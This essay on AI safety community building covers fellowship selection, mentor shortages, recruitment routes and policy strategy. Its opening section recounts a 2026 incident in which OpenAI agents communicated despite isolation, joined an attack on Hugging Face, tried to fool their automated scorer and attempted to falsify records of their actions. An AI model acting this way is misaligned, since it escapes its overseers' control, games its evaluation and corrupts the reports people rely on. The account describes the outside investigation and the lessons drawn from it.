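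The community's contribution came afterwards. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and outsiders had begun to investigate about a week later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra are METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, was working as a METR contractor.

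The investigators had much to correct, including their own assumptions. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got badly wrong beforehand. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. Most of the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas she had thought they wanted the answers to their test. On the second-to-last day of the visit, the investigators discovered that agents had also been trying to falsify the records of their own actions, which the public might not have learned from them if the visit had been two days shorter.

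This is fairly good evidence that a better-connected community helps. Cotra and Greenblatt already knew each other's work (she used one of his definitions in her interview the previous autumn), and a small group with the right background could start quickly. It is weak evidence that a larger community helps, since three experienced people did the job. OpenAI also had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, so it would have had expert advice even if METR and Redwood had never existed. METR and Redwood added a separate public account by people who had spent years thinking about why an AI system might behave like this.

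OpenAI had a lot of control over that account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. Cotra says the investigators did not see agents succeed in altering their records after the fact, but cannot rule out that some did after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted such investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as America's air-crash investigators, by law if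 necessary.

METR has called for independent investigators to trace serious misbehaviour back to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a 12-month crunch time, that could be much of the time available, so investigators would have to release partial findings along the way.

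AI companies have since pledged to embed outside evaluators, which would at least save the days spent arranging access. The pledges will be much more useful if the companies don't choose the evaluators and can't stop them from publishing. A larger field would help supply these evaluators. Ten at each of five companies would be 50 people, as many as the whole technical staff of the AI Security Institute on McAleese's list. Ideally, none of the evaluators would own shares in the company they evaluate or hope to work there next.

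The investigation's other effects are less clear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had said by the end of July that the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. The investigation's report came out on 26 August, so it cannot have caused that pause. Cotra judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

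Readers on a forum full of people who follow AI risk interpreted this differently. One seems to have thought Cotra meant that a takeover itself could come within six months, and asked how it would happen. Another explained that the six months referred only to the hidden operation. A third wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Cotra added an explanation a few days after the report came out. If people who want to understand a warning need that much clarification, conveying one to a legislature quickly will require skilled communicators as well as investigators.

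### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, and Simon Willison, a software developer, soon gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

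Here, employees of fierce competitors publicly said the same thing on the same day. Agreeing was easier because they asked for so little. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, but not a pause itself. Experts told her that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. The signers named the problem of competitive pressure and reasonably asked for help, since they could not have solved it themselves.

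OpenAI endorsed the aim. It said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This is more than companies usually concede about their main product, though OpenAI did not commit to a date or a share of its computing power. The best argument for such a vague first step is thezvi's, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that companies and governments without the groundwork for cooperation will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

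It is unclear how much of this was due to community building, because nobody seems to have published data on how the signers first came to care about the subject. The 373 safety staff that Glass.ai identified at four AI companies would make up only 28% of the 1,324 signers, even if all of them had signed. That count may be low, and the two sets of companies differ, but many of the signers probably did other work. Safety staff may have spent years informally persuading these colleagues, which would be a valuable effect of the network that no alumni survey would pick up. Or the breach may have frightened people who had never needed persuading. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

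The government they addressed was already slowing AI down in its own way. By Nolan's account, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some new models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Officials therefore had the power to act, but their most obvious lack was a settled way to decide when to use it. A few more experts in the relevant government offices might have made more difference than another thousand signatures.

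By late August, OpenAI had slowed its most advanced development while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Here too, the breach is the simplest explanation. The letter may have made it less embarrassing for a company to slow down, but that is very hard to measure.

### Will today's recruits arrive in time?

All of this helps only if people are ready before they are needed. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015 and founded Apollo Research in 2023. Cotra came across effective altruism at 13 and was in her thirties, or close to it, when she walked into OpenAI's offices. Ruth, the student introduced earlier, might need four years if she finishes her degree and then does a fellowship, while an experienced security engineer might need one.

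The table shows how many years of useful work each kind of recruit would do before crunch time begins.

| Time a recruit needs to become useful | Crunch time in 2 years | Crunch time in 6 years | Crunch time in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 years | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In her interview, Cotra expected AI systems to beat the best human experts at any remote computer job in the early 2030s, which leaves Ruth a year or two. The commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who feared that half of the newcomers will never catch up with AI researchers expected such systems in 2028. That commenter would therefore already put less effort into the early steps of the talent pipeline.

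People who run or fund programmes say that many recruits become useful within a year, so if crunch time is close, only work with much younger people, such as school pupils, loses much of its value. One added that even some school pupils become useful that quickly. They also say that AI tools can now fill gaps in a newcomer's knowledge. These people naturally remember the fast starters, but fast starters are the recruits who matter for crunch time, and programmes could reasonably select for them.

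The worry about lagging behind AI is harder to answer. It matters less that AI overtakes newcomers as researchers if they do most of their good by helping others understand the stakes. The commenter who raised this worry agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications, but pointed out that mentors gain little from working with someone who can't contribute to research, who therefore gets fewer chances to learn. And if the remaining job is to manage a team of AI agents, another AI agent may be able to do it as well as a newcomer who knows little about AI safety.

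This changes who is worth recruiting. Some work takes a long time whoever does it, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting diplomats used to the idea of a treaty. Cotra thinks people should concentrate on that work now because it is where AI systems will be least able to make up for a late start. A funder who expects crunch time in 2028 should put most of its money into experienced people and into helping them get to know their counterparts in other companies and governments. A funder who expects it in the mid-2030s still has time to start with first-year students.

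## Which people should be recruited, and what happens to those who find no place?

The choice of whom to recruit should depend on more than how soon crunch time arrives. A fellowship can take 20 people or 300. It can teach them to run experiments or organisations, and it can look for people who share a moral outlook or for anyone capable who worries about AI. Funders make all of these choices when they pay to "build the community", often without spelling them out. The best-known programmes reject most applicants, so their effect on those people matters too.

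### A few exceptional people, or many good ones?

The best argument for recruiting selectively is that talent is heavy-tailed, as 80,000 Hours believes. If so, missing one exceptional applicant does more harm than missing several good ones, and a programme should put most of its effort into finding the exceptional ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship. Ten would go on to do 100 units of useful work each, 90 would do 10 each, and the other 900 would do one each. The best 1% would do 1,000 of the 2,800 units. Selectors with perfect judgement could fill 100 places with the top two groups and get 1,900 units. A second hundred places would add only 100 more units, which would hardly justify the mentors' time.

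Real selectors make mistakes. Suppose they give the first hundred places to five of the exceptional applicants, 45 of the middle group and 50 of the rest, for a total of 1,000 units. If the second hundred places go to two more exceptional applicants, 18 from the middle group and 80 from the rest, they add 460 units. The heavy-tailed view therefore supports a small programme only if selectors can recognise exceptional people in advance. The worse they are at this, the stronger the case for more places, provided someone can teach the extra fellows.

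MATS has examined its own selection more closely than most programs have. An unsigned MATS analysis from May 2026 looked at the timed coding test that many applicants took. If one successful and one unsuccessful applicant were picked at random, the successful one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. But in three cohorts, fellows' test scores had almost no relation to the ratings their mentors gave them once they had started.

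The rest of the application was a little more informative. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates that applications could explain 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. (The summary on the same page gives "<25%", which two of these figures contradict.) Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, so some of that fit is probably due to chance.

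These results only cover people who got in, so they don't show that selection is useless. A fellow with a weak coding score probably had something else to offer, such as good publications, and that alone would make the test look uninformative. The ratings are also crude, because mentors scored fellows on four qualities but a single overall impression seems to account for 60 to 70% of the variation. MATS can probably tell weak applicants from plausible ones, but ranking people near the top is "largely guesswork", according to the analysis.

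Selection is also difficult in other fields. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists, and found that nothing they measured about applicants predicted performance in the programme or later research effort, even when they compared the top fifth of applicants with the bottom fifth. In science funding, *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* describes an earlier study in which 26 to 48% of decisions looked wrong in hindsight, although selection still worked on average.

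Selectors may also favour people like themselves. In MATS's data, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind of reference. Those referees may well know what good safety research looks like, but a gifted student who has never met anyone in the field can't get such a reference. One hiring manager, commenting on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, recalled hiring four people who did not look especially committed to EA. The manager thought the team could easily have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their CVs had missed what made them stand out.

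People who know MATS well disagree about whether its fellows are getting better. Its organisers point to rising coding scores, job placements and mentor ratings, though the May 2026 analysis shows the ratings barely moving over four cohorts. A critic who hires for another organisation thinks the typical fellow has become worse, because many couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The organisers dispute this and are happy for fellows to spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents. A better test would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides want different kinds of people.

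A sensible compromise is to admit people more freely where places are cheap. One place at MATS costs as much as putting dozens of people through BlueDot's online course. Courses can therefore afford to take many people who turn out not to suit the field, and fellowships can then choose among them based on the work they have done. Screening out dangerous people needs different methods.

### Students or people in mid-career?

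Students are cheap to reach and have not yet settled on a career. They can take a summer fellowship without selling a house or moving a family. University groups have the best record in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, but hardly any programmes for mid-career professionals existed then, so the survey is little evidence of how well those would work.

The argument for older recruits is that the field has many promising juniors but too few senior researchers to mentor them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, reaches the same conclusion. A 45-year-old who has run a laboratory or a government department brings experience that a three-month fellowship cannot teach. She may also know the people the field will need to persuade.

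Bergal would like to see programmes for mid-career professionals in the Bay Area. A first attempt, Lateral Workshop, is under way. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes it as a free three-day programme for experienced people considering a move into AI safety. Three days may be enough to help someone decide, but not to find her a job. Employers also disagree about how much she would still have to learn. Some think a competent senior professional can pick up the necessary background in weeks, while others think a research manager without a research background would struggle however long she had.

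A funder who can pay for only one new programme should probably choose one for mid-career professionals. Students already have dozens of options, and each senior recruit who can supervise others creates places for several students.

### Through effective altruism, or directly?

An organiser starting a university group today has to decide whether to advertise it as a group about doing good or a group about AI. Before 2023 organisers hardly had this choice, because so many recruits came through EA anyway.

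The strongest case for the EA route concerns crunch time, when events will move quickly, most decisions will have no written instructions, and people will fall back on what they care about. A government adviser might have an afternoon to decide whether to support a deal that benefits her own country but slightly raises the risk of human extinction. EA groups spend a lot of time discussing how much weight to give foreigners and future generations, while someone who came to AI safety because the technical problems are interesting may never have considered the question. EA also attracts people who want to do good and have no particular interest in computers. If the fears about AI turn out to be wrong, these people will still be looking for the next most useful thing to do.

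Critics of recruiting people who share EA values reply that it narrows the field. Many able people dislike EA or find it strange, and they won't join a group that seems to ask them to adopt a philosophy first. People who share values also tend to share assumptions. Suppose five advisers each get one decision in five wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they have all read the same essays and always make the same mistakes, it will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make them more confident.

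Values are also hard to check. An applicant can learn EA's vocabulary in a weekend without sharing its values, and someone who cares about the same problems may never have heard it. An organiser who thinks she is selecting for concern about future generations may instead be selecting people who enjoy spending time with EAs.

The point about crunch time still seems right, because people's values matter when they have power and little time. But an AI safety group can also discuss moral questions without requiring people to agree before they join. Recruiting people directly into AI safety is the better default now that students hear about AI risk from the news. EA groups can continue for the people they suit, as long as the best organisers don't all choose the same kind of group.

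### Plenty of researchers, few people to run things

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and that seven programmes for journalists, policy staff, founders, communicators and student organisers will train another 300. They use "generalists" to mean people who manage programmes, lead organisations or serve as chiefs of staff.

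Both figures are rough. The larger one is a projection based partly on data that stops in late 2024. It counts a part-time remote place at SPAR the same as a full-time one at MATS, and presumably counts someone who does both twice. The smaller figure includes the Pathfinder Fellowship, though most of its fellows still want to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation think the programmes that train community builders lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

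Kairos and Constellation report that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. The most striking case is IAPS's search for someone to help run its popular fellowship. These are anecdotes, and Kairos and Constellation published them while advertising a new residency for generalists. However, 80,000 Hours has heard much the same.

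Kairos and Constellation count people as qualified only if they have strong commitment to the mission, general competence and a fair knowledge of AI safety, beyond what a BlueDot course would teach. Someone who has run medical conferences for 15 years would lack that knowledge when she applied. The two organisations accept that a lawyer or accountant can do without it, but argue that a programme manager needs it to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. Some employers think this knowledge takes only weeks to learn. If they are right, hiring experienced people who lack it and giving them time to learn would end part of the shortage.

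It is also unclear whether skewed training causes the shortage. Kairos and Constellation themselves estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety today, compared with a few thousand researchers, so jobs are skewed towards research about as much as fellowships are. The shortage may exist partly because people don't want this work. 80,000 Hours says that the median community-building job pays less than the median technical one, and that helping to organise a fellowship sounds less impressive on a CV than working for a senator. It also says that it is easier to move from direct work into community building than to move back.

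### How researchers produce more researchers

*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* offers another explanation. Its author finished a selective fellowship for school pupils, then spent six months failing to get into anything else and began to ask why.

Suppose Ruth is a decent programmer but a brilliant organiser. Nearly every fellowship she hears of trains researchers, so she applies as one. If the fellowships all reject her, she may conclude that AI safety has no use for her. If she gets in, her mentor is a researcher and she mainly works on a paper, so the obvious next step is a research job. A few years later her employer needs a manager and promotes her, because she is already there and understands the work. When she starts hiring, she looks for people who have done a fellowship like hers, since she knows what it takes to do well in one.

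Many of the people who now run organisations or work on policy first had to prove themselves at research, which may be only their second-best skill. Someone just below the standard for a research fellowship might be among the best in the country at dealing with politicians, and nobody in the field would find out. By one count, there were more than 20 full-time fellowships in 2025, of which only three were for people who did not want to do research.

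The author also imagines two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and worked her way up to managing others. The other took a business degree, managed people at a technology company and moved into AI safety mid-career. The author thinks many employers would see the first as more committed, even if the second had put a lot of her free time into the cause.

The hiring manager who had recruited the four unusual candidates would also choose the former researcher, but for a different reason. A researcher can learn to manage people, while a manager may never understand the technical work well enough to set priorities. Someone who had worked in the civil service agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organisation, all of whom dropped out. The essay's author replied, "You've changed my mind".

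That reply is convincing for people who direct research. It is much weaker for people who run events, recruit staff or talk to journalists, and organisations say these are among the jobs they can't fill. Organisations also hesitate to take beginners for these jobs, because a bad operations assistant can miss a visa deadline or fail to pay the staff, while a bad junior researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time.

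### Long odds

The table gives available acceptance rates for some better-known programmes. The first three rows come from MATS's organisers and *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another unsigned MATS analysis. Pivotal, another research fellowship, gives its own rate and puts the rate for similar programmes at 1 to 5%. The last row comes from the essay on the research pipeline.

| Programme | When | Share of applicants accepted |
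|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 4.3% |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | Typical cohort | About 3% |
| Three non-research fellowships | 2025 | 2% or less |

In the summer of 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS, twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field the year before. An automated screen and a scoring system cut them to 804. Mentors were willing to take 189 of those, and 126 got offers. Of the applicants who chose experimental research, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though the comparison is blurred because people could apply in several areas at once. The non-research fellowships were even harder to get into. So plenty of people want to do something other than research, even though employers say they can't find such people.

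Applicants' odds may have stopped getting worse. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates had stayed about the same for two years because programmes had grown along with applications. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

One programme's acceptance rate also understates an applicant's chance of getting a place somewhere, since people can apply to many. If Ruth had a 5% chance at each of eight fellowships, and the decisions were independent, she would have a 34% chance of at least one offer. But the decisions are not independent, because the programmes look for similar things, so the same few people get several offers while others are rejected by all eight.

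Unsuccessful applications can take many hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours of work on a MATS application that did not lead to an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on the coding test and three on a trial task. If the unsuccessful applicants of summer 2026 spent only five hours each, their total was about 10,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. However, yeedrag found that other fellowships ask similar questions and that most of the answers could be reused.

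### Too few mentors, and what comes after

Programmes could take more people if they had more mentors. MATS had about 100 for its 120 fellows in the summer of 2026. If each of 2,000 research fellows needed two hours of mentoring a week for 12 weeks, they would need 48,000 hours in total, or 80 hours from each of the 600 technical staff on McAleese's list. Those two working weeks a year would be manageable, but most of the staff are too junior to supervise anyone. If only 150 could, each would spend eight weeks a year mentoring.

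More volunteer mentors would not necessarily help. MATS accepted 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, so it is short of people it considers good enough. Becoming a good enough mentor takes years, and if the field keeps adding beginners faster than it produces mentors, more and more beginners will have to work alone.

Even people who get into a fellowship can spend a long time on temporary funding. The main part of the MATS fellowship has usually lasted 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 75% of them get one, according to MATS. A fellow who finishes the extension without a job may then look for a personal grant or another fellowship. Nobody seems to have counted how many people rely on temporary funding in this way, or for how long. Some of the independent researchers in MATS's 2024 alumni survey may have been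 in this position, though others may have preferred to work alone.

Short grants do have benefits. Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo, said that a personal grant removed his worries about whether it was financially responsible to work on AI safety. Most MATS fellows seem to do well, since MATS says 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. Those who almost got in are more likely to be in difficulty. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes able candidates who grow discouraged and take jobs elsewhere because they need an income, and blames an "employment marketplace failure". That explanation seems fair when an organisation has a vacancy these candidates could fill, but less so when there are more good applicants than jobs.

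### What recruits give up

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had met dozens of people with experience in public health or other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI, whatever their skills or interests. It is not clear why someone who has spent ten years feeding the homeless should start over in AI.

Supporters answered that AI safety needs recruiters, managers, operations staff and communicators as well as researchers, so more people would fit than think they would. One supporter said that talented people often stay away because they underrate themselves, and knew of two doctors with a public health background who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The same supporter compared the situation to an emergency in which many people, but not everyone, should drop what they are doing.

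Two successful doctors are weak evidence, because people who gave up a good career and then found nothing are less likely to be mentioned. Displacement also weakens the case for switching when someone is already doing useful work. If a public health official merely displaces another junior applicant, AI safety gains nothing and public health loses her experience. The move makes sense if she brings something the field lacks, such as knowing how a health ministry handles an outbreak. She would be wise to get an offer, or at least try the work part-time, before she resigns.

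Another commenter proposed insurance for people who leave a job to start a community-building project. A funder would promise them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they couldn't find decent work. The commenter expected few claims, because people capable of starting such projects usually find another job. If so, the promise would cost funders little, and it would shift some of the risk to the people urging others to take it.

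A student who believes that AI will surpass human researchers in two or three years may see finishing a degree as a waste of time. Several of the people Bergal interviewed took time off university. Adam Kaufman left his studies to work at Redwood Research and is still there, and Max Nadeau took a semester off for an internship there and later became a grantmaker. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research wasn't for her, and later founded a conference. Bergal chose her interviewees because they now do work she admires, and nobody has collected the stories of students who left and regretted it.

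A semester off is a small risk, since most universities will take the student back. Dropping out for good is a much bigger one, especially for someone without savings or well-off parents. An organiser who encourages it should remember that she is talking to a 20-year-old who may admire her, and that she will not suffer the consequences if she is wrong.

### Other places to go

Programmes have begun to recruit people for work other than research. Kairos and Constellation's first Generator Residency brought 27 generalists to Berkeley in the summer of 2026 to run workshops, build a shared directory of candidates for organisations, and work as chiefs of staff. MATS (2026) has added a track for people who want to found organisations or do community building, and now plans three cohorts a year instead of two. These changes are welcome, but the number of Generator residents is about 1% of the number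 of research fellows that year.

Better rejection letters require far fewer resources. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, draws on letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all the letters invite people to apply again. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. A few contain only a couple of generic sentences.

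The better rejection letters distinguish between applicants who only just missed out, those who need more training, those who applied for the wrong kind of work and those who are unlikely to suit the field. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, and encourages overqualified applicants to teach on its courses instead. Horizon invites the best applicants rejected from its career accelerator to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists of promising candidates. MATS gave one applicant who reached its third round long, specific feedback on a trial task, though an AI system wrote much of it.

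The author would also like programmes to pass good applicants directly to one another, but doubts that organisations trust each other's judgement enough, and they may not have the staff for it. A commenter with experience of large hiring rounds added that detailed feedback can create legal risks in some countries. The commenter suggested that organisations with similar vacancies recruit together from a shared list, as some industries do.

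Reapplying works for some people. In summer 2026, MATS's returning applicants did better than first-timers. But people who have improved are also more likely to try again, so this doesn't mean that everyone should. Kairos has tried to write decision emails that nudge people towards other options if their strengths seem to lie elsewhere, without discouraging those who would take one rejection too seriously. Such emails would be easier to write if applicants knew roughly where they ranked. Someone who ranked near the top three times has good reason to try again, but an applicant who was near the bottom each time should probably be told that too, before she gives up another job offer to wait for the next round.

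## Should the community rely on quiet influence or become a mass movement?

The talent pipeline mostly serves the "inside game", a strategy of putting a few well-informed people close to the decisions and avoiding publicity. Such a person might sit on a company's board, explain a new model to a senator or draft a reporting rule.

People who favoured quiet influence had two reasons. The arguments about AI were long and technical, so an hour with one official seemed to do more good than a march. They also feared that loud warnings about how powerful AI could become would tempt somebody to build it first. That fear was reasonable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 best-seller about the danger, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

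In late 2025, Transformer credited the quiet strategy with influence on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. But by then President Trump had rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Advisers can help get rules written, but few voters may object when a new government removes them.

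Quiet work can also crowd out public campaigns. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* relayed a written complaint from Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, that many EA institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so might reduce their influence.

### The fellows in Washington

The quiet strategy got a lot of publicity in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon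 fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI.

Critics objected for different reasons. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy and its main donor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on issues where their funder had policy aims. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

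Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Congress needed technical staff so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it, and hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated it, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions.

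These are good answers to the charge that a donor was indirectly writing laws. Horizon's fellowship wasn't unusual either. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, soon reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI staffers in Congress through a science non-profit. The licensing plan that worried Raji never became law.

The answers are weaker on openness. An Open Philanthropy document from 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. That wording later disappeared from Horizon's page about the programme. In April 2023 a researcher at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, emailed an AI licensing proposal to other policy groups. He said he had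 shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was not final. That may well be true, but the request for secrecy still looks bad now that a journalist has the email.

### Why good motives don't prevent a backlash

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, offered an explanation for this kind of reaction in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who share its worries for jobs and grants, keeps some research secret and recruits students. Ngo does not accuse anyone of selfishness, and says nobody gets anything done without seeking some power. But he thinks this community does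 it more than most advocacy groups, because it cares so much about results, feels short of time and focuses on elites.

Outsiders cannot see the community's motives, only its money, jobs and secrecy, which look much the same whether it aims to protect the world or control it. People therefore judge a policy partly by who would gain power from it, and resist it even if the arguments for it are good. Ngo thinks this is a useful habit, since people often invent arguments to justify taking power. He also expected fights over power to get harder, because control over AI would attract people who are extremely good at winning them.

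He suggests that the community do more to inform the public and to stop anyone from gaining too much power. It should care more about whether decision-makers are competent, and less about whether they already worry about AI. He also suggests that it give up the idea that its job is to ensure everything goes well, because that belief leads people to try to control others, and each failure tempts them to seek more control.

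JWS, an EA Forum writer who had also worried about the field's "legitimacy problem", named this one of the best posts of 2024. A later reviewer gave it a score of zero, arguing that AI safety will become polarised in the United States as more people notice it, no matter how its advocates behave. Both could be right, since more openness would not have prevented every attack on Horizon but would have left less for a journalist to reveal.

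The fight over OpenAI's board in November 2023 shows that formal power can achieve little without legitimacy. The board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace three of those four directors.

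Many people saw this as a coup by the safety community. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused them, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the community was blamed for a coup that nobody had attempted. A fuller explanation at the time might have helped, though the employees also had a lot of money at stake.

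### Attacks from the other side

In 2023, critics said the network served AI companies. By 2025, some of the industry and the Trump administration were treating it as an enemy. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation in its own favour. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht wrote that senior officials were watching where AI safety groups got their money and readily dismissed much of the advice they could link to major funders, though he named no officials. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's complaint about Horizon for a conservative audience.

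The industry also built a political operation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are funds that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran for Congress and lost in the June 2026 Democratic primary. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Public First, a rival group whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent $15 million to help him.

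The victory cost the winners future donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned gift of another $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. Ngo's argument applies to companies too. People resist them when they seek power, and a well-funded safety group should expect the same resistance even when its position is popular.

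### The case for a crowd

Alex McCoy and John Sherman think the community must not stay quiet. McCoy builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First. Sherman, a former television producer, runs the AI Risk Network. He and the Center for AI Safety parted ways over inflammatory remarks soon after it hired him.

McCoy told Transformer in the spring of 2026 that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that organised groups of voters would shape what it did. The AI safety community will never match the industry's money, so it needs allies who can bring people. They might be workers afraid for their jobs, parents worried about what chatbots do to their children, or families with a data centre going up behind the local school. In his view, all these problems arise because a few billionaires and executives have enormous power and nobody to restrain them.

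Sherman cares most about extinction, but wants to bring people to the subject by "side roads". He would like large numbers of ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar case for town halls, unions and churches, with concern about the concentration of power as the common ground.

A mass movement would need different recruits. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, already trains people to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Sherman would also want people who never intend to work in AI safety and who would be more useful to him in Baltimore than in Berkeley.

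### Leicht's objections

Leicht thinks AI safety has two valuable assets, the respect that its experts enjoy and the public's genuine support for regulation. He fears that a deliberately built movement would waste both, for these reasons:

- A movement can't easily change its demands. If one had formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, he thinks its main demand would be basically unworkable today.
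- Its members couldn't tell whether they were winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits if they need to, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.
- More popular causes would take it over. Anger about jobs, inequality or the environment would bring in most of the members, who could then get what they want without doing anything about extinction.
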